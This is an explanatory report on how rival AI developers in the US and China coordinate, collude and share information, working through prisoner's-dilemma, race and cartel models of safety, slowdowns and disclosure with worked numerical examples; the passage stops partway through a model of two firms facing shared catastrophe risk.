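# How rival AI developers coordinate, collude and share information

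## Who the rivals are and what counts as coordination

A frontier developer is a company or state project that builds AI systems at or near the highest capability yet reached. A handful of American companies fit this description, and several Chinese ones come close. Each decides how fast to train, how much to test and when to release partly by guessing what the others will do. Economists have long studied this mutual guessing among firms that set prices, and political scientists have long studied it among states that build weapons. Research on AI competition borrows most of its ideas from these two fields.

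Coordination, in the broad sense, means that rivals adjust their conduct to one another, with or without an agreement. Collusion is narrower and means that rivals agree to limit competition between them, possibly harming customers or outsiders. A joint slowdown for safety could be both, which is a large part of why the subject is hard.

### The competitors in late 2026

The leading American companies are Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI. In China, Moonshot AI, DeepSeek and Z.ai make some of the strongest models, while much larger firms such as ByteDance and Tencent compete with them for users. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that benchmarks AI models, combines nine tests of coding, science, office work and general knowledge into one index. Its October 2026 edition gave these scores:

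| Developer | Country | Best model | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | US | Claude Opus 5.5 | 58 |
| OpenAI | US | GPT-6 Astra | 57 |
| Google | US | Gemini 4 Argon | 50 |
| Moonshot AI | China | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 46 |
| DeepSeek | China | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 32 |
| Z.ai | China | GLM-5.3 | 32 |

The ranking varies by task. Kimi K3.1 Pro came first on one of the nine tests and a Meta model on another.

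How far Chinese developers trail depends heavily on the test. Bloomberg Intelligence put the gap at only 3%, because DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 81.1 on the LiveBench test against 83.4 for Anthropic's model, according to Mint's *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%*. Stanford University's 2026 AI Index found an American lead of 2.7% in March and described the gap as effectively closed, according to Business Today's *China narrows AI gap with US to near zero, Stanford report shows*. But a version of that DeepSeek model scored 26 points below the leader on Artificial Analysis's index, which had just been rebuilt so that 60% of it rests on private questions or withheld answers. With that change, the gap between the best model overall and the best open-weight model (one that anyone can download and run, or soon will be able to) grew from 3 points to 12. The new tests also leave the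 top models more room to improve, which could also widen the gap, so it is hard to tell how much of the increase comes from models tuned to public questions, but in either case a gap of a few percent on a public test is weak evidence of parity.

Estimates in months are more useful here because a slowdown is also measured in months. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, finds that every model at the frontier since 2023 has been American and that Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14. In April 2026, the US government's testing centre, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), put one model about eight months behind, in NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro*. Its British counterpart, the AI Security Institute, put the same model four to seven months behind and estimated that the gap had been six to ten months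 for most of 2025, according to NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*. In late November, Ahmed (2026) wrote of a lag of up to nine months in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, and pointed to export controls and a crackdown on distillation, the training of one model on another's outputs. Together, these estimates suggest a gap of four to nine months, while the two American leaders are a single point apart.

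The American and Chinese governments stand behind the companies, and their positions differ. The US restricts China's access to advanced chips. According to NIST, CAISI's parent agency, President Trump's AI Action Plan also directs CAISI to evaluate Chinese models and assess the state of international competition. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) quote Trump's slogan "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" as a sign of how firmly the idea of a race has taken hold in the US. They judge that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. However, their paper argues against racing, and China's intentions are hard to judge from outside. Its spending is also hard to measure. American private investment in AI reached $285.9 billion in 2025, more than 20 times the Chinese figure, but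 Business Today notes that the comparison probably misses much of China's state-backed funding.

### Four kinds of conduct

Talk of "coordination" among these rivals tends to run four things together.

Rivals can act alike without agreeing to or even communicating. Mint describes a price war among Chinese developers, in a market with more than 1,100 language models. In a price war, each firm cuts its price because the others have cut theirs. A race to the bottom on safety would work the same way, with each rival cutting safety effort because the others might.

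In an agreement to limit competition, each side commits on the condition that the other does too. OpenAI came close to offering such a commitment in 2018, when it promised to stop competing with and start assisting any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building artificial general intelligence first. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) cites the promise as an example of a step against a harmful race. But the promise was one-sided, and would have become an agreement only if another project had taken it up. The September 2026 proposals for a joint slowdown go further because they need several companies to act together.

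Sharing information is a separate category, since members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, can pass each other safety findings without any of them promising to train or release less. How much a rival learns from such a message depends on how easily the sender could have faked it. *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (Rosenstock, 2023) applies signalling theory to this question: a published set of ethical principles carries information only if companies that publish principles behave differently from those that don't. Companies can send signals that take little effort without changing their behaviour. Signals that require a sacrifice are more convincing, but a company may be unable to make that sacrifice and stay competitive.

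Verification means checking by evidence that a rival does what it has agreed to do. The nearest AI example so far is partial. In July 2026 the British and American institutes jointly tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 on 41 real browser vulnerabilities, and it scored 32.2% against 76.2% for the leading US models, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. The test measured what a finished model could do without relying on Moonshot's own claims. But verifying a slowdown agreement would require facts that the test could not establish, such as how much computing power Moonshot was using that month or whether it was keeping a promise about its next model.

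### The prisoner's dilemma

Suppose two developers, A and B, each choose between "careful" (test thoroughly, release late) and "fast". The payoffs are invented, higher is better, and A's comes first.

| | B careful | B fast |
|---|---|---|
| **A careful** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A fast** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B is careful, A gets 3 by being careful and 5 by being fast. If B is fast, A gets 0 by being careful and 1 by being fast. So A goes fast whatever it expects B to do, B reasons the same way, and they get 1 each when they could have had 3 each by being careful. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by defecting, but all do worse if everyone defects than if all cooperate.

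Of the four corners, the one where both go fast is also the only Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no player gains by changing its own choice alone. A Nash equilibrium is not necessarily a good outcome.

Repetition can change this. Suppose A and B play every year with no fixed last year, and each stays careful as long as the other does but goes fast forever after a breach. A developer that breaks the deal gains 2 this year (5 instead of 3) and loses 2 in every later year (1 instead of 3). Whether the breach is worthwhile depends on the discount factor δ, the weight between 0 and 1 that a player gives to the next period's payoff relative to this period's. The later losses are worth 2δ/(1 − δ) today, which is at least as large as the gain of 2 when δ is one half or more. Rivals can therefore keep the deal without a court to enforce it, but only if they are at least that patient.

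The discount factor reflects both a company's patience and how likely it thinks another round is. A company that thinks there may be no next round, because the winner of this one will be too far ahead to catch, should weight the future less, which makes the deal harder to sustain. The rule also assumes that each side notices a breach within the year. Repetition makes cooperation possible but doesn't guarantee it, because both companies going fast forever is still an equilibrium of the repeated game.

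### When cooperation becomes likelier

Askell and colleagues, who were all at OpenAI when they wrote, argue that AI safety has this structure. Companies usually make products safe because customers, courts and regulators punish them when they don't. All three pressures are weaker for AI, because buyers cannot see how safe a complex model is, regulators struggle to measure it, and much of the harm may fall on people who never bought anything. If coming first is worth more than coming second, a company that cuts its testing improves its own expected place and worsens everyone else's, which gives the others a reason to cut too. Drug companies also gain from reaching the market early, but Askell and colleagues suggest that they don't race to the bottom in the same way because law and liability make them bear more of the cost of failures.

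Their remedy starts from an inequality. Let *p* be the probability that A assigns to B being careful. A does better by being careful when

*p·a* + (1 − *p*)·*b* > *p·c* + (1 − *p*)·*d*

where *a* is A's payoff if both are careful, *b* if only A is, *c* if only B is, and *d* if neither is. Five things therefore help: more trust (a higher *p*), more to gain from mutual care (a higher *a*), less to lose from being careful alone (a higher *b*), less to gain from exploiting a careful rival (a lower *c*), and a worse outcome when everyone races (a lower *d*).

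With the payoffs in the table, the inequality fails for every value of *p*, so trust alone does nothing in a true prisoner's dilemma. If fines or lost customers cut the reward for going fast alone from 5 to 2, being careful is better for A whenever it thinks B is more likely than not to be careful. If A also has some protection when it is careful and B is not, so that *b* rises from 0 to 0.5, A needs only more than a one-in-three chance that B will be careful. Trust can matter only once the payoffs have changed enough, so changing them should come before building trust.

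Askell and colleagues say that companies can cooperate on safety while still competing on everything else. They also note that a price war is a collective-action problem for companies but benefits customers, and that antitrust law exists partly to stop companies from solving it. Whether it is good for companies to solve a collective-action problem therefore depends on whom the problem harms.

The argument is conceptual and has no data behind it. It assumes at least a moderate advantage to moving first, which the authors admit may not hold, and it treats companies as caring only about profit, which they call a worst case. They also observe that the problem is worse when the front-runners are close, because a small cut in care can then change who leads. This is directly relevant to 2026, since the October scores put Anthropic and OpenAI much closer to each other than either is to DeepSeek.

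### What a third developer changes

Two-player reasoning leaves out a good deal, as adding a third developer, C, shows. In this example, the payoffs are again invented. Each developer gets 3 if all are careful and 1 if all go fast. If only one goes fast, it gets 6 and the two careful ones get 1 each. If two go fast, they get 2 each and the careful one gets 0. Going fast is still each developer's best choice, whatever the others do.

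Suppose first that A and B sign a binding pact to be careful and C stays out. C goes fast and gets 6, while A and B get 1 each, the same as in an open race. A binding pact between A and B would have solved the problem if they were the only developers, but here it benefits only C.

Suppose next that all three have agreed to be careful. A and C can make a side deal in which C goes fast, A stays careful, and they split the proceeds. Together they get 7, or 3.5 each, which is more than the 3 each had before. B, which kept the agreement, gets 1. The Nash test misses this threat because it only checks whether one player would gain by changing its choice alone.

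Retaliation also works differently among three rivals than between two, because it can hurt a rival that kept to the agreement as well as the one that cheated. If C alone breaks the agreement and A responds by going fast, C's payoff drops from 6 to 2, as intended, but B's drops from 1 to 0 even though B kept to the agreement. This gives B a reason to oppose the retaliation or to stop being careful as well.

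The current political debate is about the outsider, in this case China. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, favours pacing, which means limiting AI progress to a rate that safety work can match. He argues that American companies can slow down only by as much as their lead over China, or Chinese projects that have not slowed will pull ahead. Qian quotes him in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* and reports asking people in Washington how large a lead would be enough. Nobody had a clear answer. Qian finds that most of China's supposed advantages matter little for a slowdown. Cheap electricity, for instance, does not replace the advanced chips that Chinese developers lack. David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, by contrast, took the success of the Chinese model Kimi K3 as proof that the US must not slow down through excessive regulation, NDTV reports.

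The dispute is over whether C can get its 6. If C is too far behind to overtake A and B during the pause, a pact between those two may be worth nearly as much as a pact among all three. By that reasoning, a lag of four to nine months leaves room for a short pause but very little for a long one. This lag is a rough guide at best, because the figures describe released models and the gap would change once the leaders slowed.

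### What kinds of evidence there are

Formal models show what follows from stated assumptions, such as the threshold of one half above, and help identify arguments whose conclusions don't follow from their assumptions, but they can't establish the real payoffs. Experiments with people or language models as players can test the effect of one condition at a time, but the stakes are nothing like those of a company or a state. Cartels and arms-control treaties involve real stakes and real cheating. Their record is lopsided, however, because cartels that nobody caught left few traces, and arms-control treaties could cover missiles, which are easier to count than training runs.

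The conduct of AI developers is the most direct evidence but also the thinnest, because there are few episodes, all recent, and many of the accounts come from the companies involved. Legal sources establish what rivals may agree to and at what risk, but not what they would want to agree to. Technical work on verification limits what can be concluded from the other sources, because the threat of retaliation doesn't deter anyone from breaking an agreement if the breach would go undetected.

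## Models of the race: how the number of rivals and what they know affect safety

The payoff tables in the last section assumed that developers gain by going fast. Models of technology races instead start from the assumptions that safety work slows developers down, that the winner gains most and that a disaster would hurt everyone, and derive how much safety the rivals would choose. Researchers can use these models to study what changes when another rival joins or when everyone learns how far ahead the leader is.

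### One race, one winner

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models *n* teams competing to build the first powerful AI, and several later models extend it. Each team has a capability between 0 and a maximum µ, with every value equally likely, and picks a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works as intended, so a winner at 0.7 has a 30% chance of causing a disaster.

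A team's own success is worth 1 to it and a disaster is worth 0. A rival's success is worth 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. At *e* = 0 a team does not mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The maximum µ sets how much talent and resources matter compared with cutting corners. If µ is 10, a team that drops every precaution gains only one point, while differences in talent and resources can separate teams by up to ten.

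Suppose every team knows every other team's capability. Let Δ be the gap between the two strongest teams and *S* the leader's safety level. The runner-up can win by setting its own safety just below *S* − Δ, which gives it an expected payoff of about *S* − Δ. If it lets the leader win, it gets (1 − *e*)*S*. It therefore gains by overtaking whenever *S* is greater than Δ/*e*, so the leader can set its safety no higher than Δ/*e* if it wants to stay in front. If the gap is at least *e*, the leader can choose complete safety. With *e* = 1 and a gap of 0.2, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.2 and accepts an 80% chance of disaster, because anything safer would let the runner-up pass it.

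The number of teams matters because it affects this gap. The more teams there are in the same range, the closer the top two tend to be: the average gap is µ/(*n* + 1). Averaged over all possible capabilities, the risk of disaster when µ is at least *e* is

1 − µ/(*e*(*n* + 1)) + (µ − *e*)ⁿ⁺¹/(*e*(*n* + 1)µⁿ)

With µ = 2 and *e* = 1, this comes to 42% for two teams and 67% for five.

Once the capabilities are known, however, a sixth team far behind the others changes nothing. In late 2026, the pressure on Anthropic in this model would come from OpenAI and not from DeepSeek or Z.ai. (Nobody knows how to convert benchmark scores into Δ, so the model gives no figure for that pressure.)

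Armstrong and colleagues conclude that encouraging teams to merge is the most useful way to reduce their number. Going from three teams to two cuts the risk from 53% to 42% at the same settings. But that calculation treats the merged team as no stronger than any other. If the second and third teams merged, they could become a stronger runner-up, which would narrow the gap with the leader and make the leader less safe than before.

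### What the teams know

Armstrong and colleagues also solve the model under two other conditions. In the first, no team knows any team's capability, including its own, and every team chooses the same safety level, µ/(*en*), capped at 1. The researchers think this is close to the real situation, since organisations know their resources but not how hard AI is to build. In the second, each team knows only its own capability, *x*, and chooses a safety level of *x*/(*en* − *e* + 1), again capped at 1, so the weakest teams take the most risk.

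The formulas give these chances of disaster for two pairs of settings:

| What each team knows | Two teams (µ = 2, *e* = 1) | Five teams (µ = 2, *e* = 1) | Two teams (µ = 1, *e* = 0.5) | Five teams (µ = 1, *e* = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% | 60% | 0% | 60% |
| Its own capability | 33% | 67% | 56% | 72% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% | 42% | 67% |

In every column, the race is safest when teams know nothing. A team that knows nothing cannot tell whether cutting corners would win it the race or only add risk to a race it would have won anyway, so it cuts fewer corners.

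Whether it is safer for teams to know only their own capability or everyone's depends on the model's settings. If teams know only their own, the winner is dangerous only if it is weak, and a weak team wins only if all the others are weak too. If they know everyone's, the winner is dangerous whenever the runner-up is close. When capability matters a great deal, a close runner-up is much more likely than a field of weak teams. With µ = 10, *e* = 1 and two teams, there is a 4% chance that both are weak enough to cut corners and a 19% chance that they are close enough to race. The risk of disaster is about 1% when teams know only their own capability and 10% when they know everyone's. When µ and *e* are both low, most teams count as weak, and knowing everyone's capability can be safer because a team with a comfortable lead can see that it has one.

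More teams mean more danger, except when teams know only their own capability and µ is high. In that case, a larger field lowers the risk because the winner is less likely to be weak. At µ = 4 and *e* = 0.5, the risk falls from 4.7% with two teams to 4.0% with five. The effect is small, and it disappears if the teams learn each other's capabilities.

### When the weaker side can still win

In that model the highest score always wins, which is a strong assumption about research. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) relaxes it for a race between two states. It adds a parameter *m*, the decisiveness of the race, which measures how reliably a lead turns into victory. A state whose score is 0.2 higher than its rival's, after the deduction for safety, wins 55% of the time if *m* is 1 and 88% of the time if *m* is 10. As *m* grows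 without limit, the model approaches the one above.

More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because a small cut in safety greatly improves a state's odds of winning. Decisiveness also affects whether races are safer when states know each other's capabilities. In a simulation with µ = 1.44 and enmity of 0.9, public knowledge was riskier than private knowledge when decisiveness (*m*) was above about 6 and safer when it was below. Under public knowledge, states compete less if they discover a wide gap in capabilities and race harder if they discover a narrow one. When decisiveness is low, luck plays a large part and even close rivals gain little by racing harder, so the first effect is stronger.

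The claim that knowing about rivals is dangerous therefore holds mainly for races in which a small lead decides the outcome. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that a small lead decides little while a field is young, and more as the remaining steps become clear. They give the example of the atomic bomb. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists in rival countries were still publishing results on fission. By 1942 the estimates had narrowed, and the US was spending heavily and working in secret. By that reasoning, rivals should be open about their capabilities early in a race and guarded later. The paper treats large language models as a field where hype had exceeded progress, but it came out before any of the models in the October 2026 ranking existed.

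The paper also sorts historical races by whether capabilities were public and whether the rivals were close. In the late 1950s, Khrushchev boasted about Soviet missile production without showing the missiles, and the US Air Force believed the US was far behind. The US built quickly, and by 1961 it had 40 intercontinental missiles to the Soviet Union's four. Sputnik was a public demonstration by a close rival, and the US launched its own satellite four months later. Both cases fit the model's predictions about who speeds up. They are weaker evidence about safety, because they mainly document faster building, while the model is about accidents that harm everyone. The cases were also chosen to illustrate the theory, so they don't test it.

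### Many rounds and many teams

Developers release many products on the way to whatever the final prize is, and earn money from each. Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019), in *To regulate or not*, model this as a race of *W* rounds among *N* teams. In every round each team plays SAFE or UNSAFE. Playing SAFE costs *c*. Playing UNSAFE costs nothing and makes a team *v* times as fast. The teams divide a market worth *b* in proportion to their speed. With probability *p* an inspection finds out the unsafe teams, which then earn nothing in that round while the safe ones share the whole market. If *k* teams play SAFE and at least one does not, the payoffs in a round are

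SAFE: (1 − *p*)·*b*/(*k* + *v*(*N* − *k*)) + *p*·*b*/*k* − *c*

UNSAFE: (1 − *p*)·*v*·*b*/(*k* + *v*(*N* − *k*))

With five teams, *b* = 6, *c* = 1 and *v* = 1.5, each team earns 0.20 per round if all are safe. If one turns unsafe and nobody can find out, it earns 1.64 and the others drop to 0.09. An even chance of being found out cuts the unsafe team's expected earnings to 0.82, still about four times what it earned by being safe. Counting only this per-round income, the chance of being found out would have to be about 88% before being unsafe earned no more than being safe.

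The race ends with a much larger prize, *B*. The unsafe teams share it, or all the teams do if everyone was safe. But a team that is always unsafe has a probability *r* of a setback that wipes out everything it has earned.

Han and colleagues simulate a population of 100 players who tend to copy whoever is earning more, rather than calculating best replies. Some players are always safe, some are never safe, and others are conditionally safe, meaning they start safe but turn unsafe after seeing anyone else act unsafely.

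In a short race the prize is worth far more than the income from the rounds, and safe behaviour tends to spread only if

*r* > 1 − 1/(*v*·*N*·*H*)

where *H* is 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/*N*. With *v* = 1.5, the probability of a setback has to exceed 78% for two teams, 88% for three and 94% for five. Yet the teams would earn more on average by all being safe as soon as *r* passes 33%, however many of them there are. For five teams, then, there is a range from 33% to 94% in which all would gain from safety and imitation leads them away from it. The range grows with *N* because a safe team wins something only when every other team is also safe, and one unsafe team is enough to take the prize.

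The chance of being caught does not appear in that condition. An unsafe team that is caught loses one round's sales, which hardly matters when the prize is close. Conditional safety doesn't help either, because the race ends before retaliation does much damage.

Inspections and the threat of retaliation both matter in a long race, where most of the money comes from the rounds. With two teams, *b* = 4, *c* = 1 and *v* = 1.5, unconditional safety spreads without detection only if *r* is above 64%. With a 50% chance of detection, it spreads at any *r*. Conditional safety spreads without detection if *r* is above just 25%. So a developer that expects years of competition should respond to inspections and the threat of retaliation, while one that thinks the decisive breakthrough is months away should largely ignore them.

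Han and colleagues also recommend encouraging risk-taking in some long races because it raises "social welfare", by which they mean the teams' average payoff. Their supplement considers disasters that hurt rival teams too, but it never counts harm to users and bystanders. This omission matters more as the number of teams grows, because each new team pays the full cost of safety while the market stays the same size. With *b* = 6 and no detection, two teams are better off as a group if everyone is unsafe, up to a setback probability of 33%. With five teams, that threshold rises to 83%. If a technology's failures may harm outsiders, this is a reason for outsiders to regulate it, and the recommendation to encourage risk-taking does not carry over. The direction of these results is also more useful than the percentages, because half a dozen companies with their own strategists don't behave much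 like the model's hundred players copying one another.

### The laggard that gambles

*Safety Not Guaranteed*, a working paper by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), models two states that can choose to wait, unlike the teams in the models so far. In each period, a state can deploy the most powerful version of a technology that it knows how to build, deploy a weaker version that it understands better, or wait. Its knowledge grows by chance through three levels. The most powerful version carries the highest risk of disaster, and the weaker one, a step below it, carries less. A state at the top level can deploy safely.

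A wider gap always made the leader safer in the first model above, but here it can be worse. A state that is behind, hates the thought of losing and has a crude version that might work will deploy it at once, because waiting would probably mean defeat. If it caught up, it could get the same performance from a version it understood better. When enmity is moderate, or the crude version is unlikely to work, the trailing state waits and a wider gap is safer.

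These results disagree because the two models give the laggard different chances. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the second team can win only by beating the leader's score, so a team far behind gives up. Stafford and colleagues' model lets the laggard win if the leader has held off or failed. Which model is closer to AI depends on whether a developer some months behind could gain a decisive advantage by deploying a poorly tested system early. If the best system always dominates, the main worry is the runner-up, but if a rough system is enough to gain that advantage, the danger may come from a capable rival in third or fourth place.

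Stafford and colleagues also modeled a race with three players. A single leader with two laggards was safest when enmity was fairly low or the crude system was weak, and a three-way tie was safest when enmity was high and the crude system was strong. In between, two leaders and one laggard could be safest. This last arrangement resembles late 2026, with two American companies almost level and the rest behind. However, these results come from numerical examples, and nobody has measured enmity or the value of a crude system for the real competitors.

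These models of rival teams and states agree that lowering enmity reduces the risk or leaves it unchanged, regardless of the gap or what the rivals know.

### Three kinds of shared information

Calls for rivals to "share information" can refer to three kinds of information. Learning how capable a rival is changes what a developer expects of the race, learning how to build more capable systems changes its own position in the race, and learning how to make systems safe changes how much it must give up to make them safe. The models treat these kinds differently, and results for one do not carry over to the others.

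The three information conditions differ in what developers know about a rival's capability. This knowledge improves safety most when the rivals are far apart in capability or luck strongly affects the outcome, and it reduces safety most when they are close and a small lead decides the race.

Sharing know-how that builds capability narrows the gap between the leader and the runner-up. Since the leader's safety is Δ/*e*, a transfer that halves the gap must also halve the runner-up's enmity to keep the leader as safe as before. It might reduce enmity somewhat, since Armstrong and colleagues list shared technology among the ways to build trust. In Stafford and colleagues' model, help can again raise or lower the risk. It can dissuade a laggard that was about to gamble, but it can also lead one that had given up to gamble. They add that if spying makes every secret short-lived, a state with a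 temporary lead has a reason to use it quickly.

Stafford and Trager (2022) start from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which nuclear powers share civilian technology with states that promise not to build weapons. A similar transfer in a technology race would give the laggard some of the technology's benefits on the condition that it leaves the race. This would avoid strengthening a runner-up, provided that the laggard really leaves.

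In Armstrong and colleagues' model, sharing safety methods lowers the risk. A new method that halves the capability a team must give up for each unit of safety has the same effect as doubling µ. With everyone's capability known and *e* = 1, doubling µ from 1 to 2 cuts the risk from 67% to 42% for two teams and from 83% to 67% for five.

Safety advances can raise the overall risk when rivals are able to wait. Stafford and colleagues give an example with enmity of 0.3 and one state ahead of the other. When deploying at the limit of one's knowledge carries more than about a 20% chance of disaster, both states hold off, and they deploy only the weaker version if they draw level. Between 17% and 20%, the state that is behind still holds off. Below 17%, both deploy their most powerful version at every stage. A safety advance that cut the chance of disaster from 21% to 16% would raise the overall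 risk, because the many extra deployments would outweigh the small gain in the safety of each one. Further advances would reduce the risk.

Whether shared safety research helps thus depends on what the rivals were doing before it was shared. If they were already deploying everything they could build, both models imply that it helps. If fear of an accident was holding them back, a small improvement may lead them to deploy while most of the danger remains. Stafford and colleagues suggest that researchers could in that case wait until they have a large improvement to share. They also find that small improvements are more likely to help between bitter enemies, who would have deployed anyway.

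Real messages often mix the three kinds. A paper on how to stop a model from helping with cyberattacks may also reveal how good the model is at them. A demonstration proves that something is possible, which can be the most valuable know-how, even though it reveals no method.

### When a developer reveals its progress by choice

All of these models fix in advance who knows what, and Emery-Xu and colleagues list voluntary disclosure as future work. Still, the formulas show who would gain from openness. Suppose there are two developers, with µ = 2 and *e* = 1, and A has a capability of 1. If each knows only its own capability, A chooses a safety level of 0.5. If both capabilities are public, A can choose a safety level of 0.8 when its rival's capability is 0.2, but must drop to 0.2 when its rival's capability is 0.8. A wins in every case, and its expected payoff equals its safety level because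 that is the probability that its AI works. So A gains from openness if its lead is more than 0.5 and loses if it is less. A would have to guess the size of its lead before deciding whether to reveal anything.

A developer far behind can also gain from openness, as long as *e* is below 1. It will lose anyway and would prefer the winner to be careful, so it benefits if the leader knows there is no need to hurry. But a close rival would like to be mistaken for a distant one, since a leader that relaxes is easier to overtake. Claims of weakness are therefore hard to believe without evidence, as are claims of strength. Khrushchev wanted the US to conclude that it had lost the missile race, but the US could neither check his boast nor ignore it, so it built more missiles. Accurate figures might have prevented the build-up, as Emery-Xu and colleagues point out, but they would have shown how weak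 the Soviet Union was.

Evidence that is hard to fake works better. The American and Soviet hydrogen bomb tests of 1952 and 1953 left little doubt about what each side could do, and Emery-Xu and colleagues cite them as attempts to deter rivals. Rosenstock's point about signals that are easy to send also applies to claims of progress, so a working model that outsiders can test is more convincing than an announcement.

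When developers can prove their leads, rivals can also draw conclusions from silence. If developers with wide leads lose little by showing them, rivals will suspect that a developer that shows nothing has a narrow lead. Some developers with middling leads will then prefer to reveal them, which makes rivals more suspicious of those that stay silent. Disclosure can spread in this way without any agreement.

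Developers stop disclosing their capabilities when proving them would do too much harm, since a demonstration may attract new competitors or give away the method. Studies of conventional arms races, which Emery-Xu and colleagues review, find a further motive for secrecy: states that others think are weak tend to arm in private because they hope to bargain from a stronger position later. States may prefer secrecy even when it makes war more likely. Unlike states, companies have to release products to earn money, and each release shows roughly what they can do. They can still hide the progress they have made since their last release.

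### How much rests on the assumptions

Models with a single prize make the race look more dangerous than it would be if the losers also gained something. Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, test this by letting every developer promise to donate part of any enormous profit to good causes. The promise has the same effect as reducing enmity because it makes winning less valuable relative to losing. If the winner gives away half, and developers think such donations are 40% as bad as a disaster, effective enmity falls from 1 to 0.625. At µ = 2 with all capabilities public, the risk of disaster drops from 42% to 28% for two teams and from 67% to 52% for five. The promise takes effect only if every competitor signs, and Bova and colleagues acknowledge that a winner might be powerful enough to break it. The calculation also suggests that a market with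 room for several profitable developers would be safer than a winner-take-all race, even without the promise.

Having teams choose only once is another simplification. When they choose repeatedly, as in Han and colleagues' model, detection and retaliation have some effect if the race is long. When they can wait before choosing, a team that is behind may gamble. But rivals in these models cannot negotiate a slowdown, or secretly make progress while pretending to observe one.

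Equal enmity between all rivals is hard to defend when some are companies in the same city and others answer to rival governments. The reasoning behind Δ/*e* can be extended by requiring the leader to keep its safety level below Δ/*e* for each rival, using that rival's own gap and enmity. Suppose the runner-up is 0.2 behind but fairly friendly, with *e* = 0.25, and a third developer is 0.5 behind with *e* = 1. The runner-up alone would limit the leader's safety level to 0.8, but the third developer lowers that limit to 0.5. An American developer could therefore be under more pressure from a hostile Chinese project months behind it than from a friendlier domestic competitor that is nearly level.

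Most of the models also assume that developers can only make their systems safer by slowing down. Some safety work probably pays for itself, since customers want systems that follow instructions and don't fail, and to that extent the models overstate how much a careful developer gives up. But customers are less likely to reward precautions that they cannot see or that protect only other people, a problem Askell and colleagues described.

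The basic model also assumes that only the winner can cause a disaster, which makes the race look safer than it is, because every AI developer tests and releases systems along the way. Emery-Xu and colleagues therefore let the loser's safety count for up to half of the total. Each state then benefits less from its own precautions and takes fewer of them. The loser, usually the weaker and less careful side, also adds to the danger. When neither side knows its own or its rival's capability and enmity is 0.9, the safety level falls by as much as 45%.

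## Models of agreement: when rivals can slow down together without an enforcer

The race models leave out agreements to slow down. If no court or government enforces such an agreement, it lasts only as long as each party does better by keeping it than by breaking it. Economists worked out when this condition holds by studying price-fixing cartels, whose members also can't sue a member that cheats.

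### The cartel condition

A textbook calculation, used here only as an illustration, isolates the effects of extra rivals and slow detection. In it, *N* identical firms agree on a high price and share the profit equally. A firm that slightly undercuts the others takes the whole profit until they notice, after which the agreement collapses and nobody earns anything more from it. *The Economics of Tacit Collusion* (Ivaldi, Jullien and colleagues, 2003) shows that if the others notice after one period, the agreement holds when the discount factor δ is at least 1 − 1/*N*.

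It is easy to add a detection lag, the time between a rival's breach and the others' learning of it. Suppose the lag is *L* periods and the shared profit is 1 per period. Keeping the agreement is worth (1/*N*)/(1 − δ), and cheating is worth (1 − δᴸ)/(1 − δ). The agreement therefore holds when

δᴸ ≥ 1 − 1/*N*

The lowest discount factors that satisfy this are:

| Firms | Others notice after 1 period | Others notice after 4 periods |
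|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.84 |
| 5 | 0.80 | 0.95 |

A discount factor of 0.50 corresponds to an interest rate of 100% per period, so almost any two firms could keep the agreement if they noticed breaches quickly. With five firms and a lag of four periods, the agreement holds only if the rate is about 6% or lower.

Adding firms weakens the agreement because a firm that cheats has more rivals to take customers from and loses a smaller share of the joint profit when the agreement collapses. Slow detection makes both problems worse. At a discount factor of 0.9, ten firms can hold an agreement if cheating is detected after one period, five if detection takes two periods, three if it takes three, and only two if it takes four.

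An agreement lasts only if the member with the least to lose from its collapse keeps to it. A member with a share *s* of the profit will do so only if δᴸ ≥ 1 − *s*, so a firm with a tenth of the profit needs a discount factor of at least 0.9 even when detection takes just one period. Ivaldi and colleagues caution that unequal shares usually reflect deeper differences in costs or products. Among AI developers, the member with the least to lose is the one that gains least from the status quo, which is probably not the leader.

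Ivaldi and colleagues add that the threat of retaliation works only if the other firms would want to carry it out when the time came. They also point out that the theory identifies which agreements could last but doesn't predict whether firms will reach one.

### Two firms and a shared danger

Like a cartel member that cheats, a developer that breaks a slowdown harms its partners, but it may also help cause a disaster that ruins everyone, including itself. That risk gives it a reason for restraint that no cartel member has. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) ask when that reason is strong enough for two profit-maximising firms to slow down without government intervention.

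Each firm in the model chooses a speed between 0 (pausing) and 1 (racing) and can change it at any time. A year at full speed adds one unit of capability. A safety threshold, which represents the state of alignment research or of society's preparations, rises by *g* units a year whatever the firms do, where *g* is between 0 and 1. There is no danger while the more capable firm is at or below the threshold. Whenever it is above, both firms face a yearly hazard, λ, of a disaster that permanently ends their profits. The hazard can be constant or can rise with the distance above the threshold.

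Each unit of a firm's own capability raises its profit by α, and each unit of its rival's capability lowers it by a smaller amount, β. If both firms race, each firm's profit therefore grows by α − β a year. If both pace, meaning that they keep level with the threshold, it grows by only *g*(α − β) a year.

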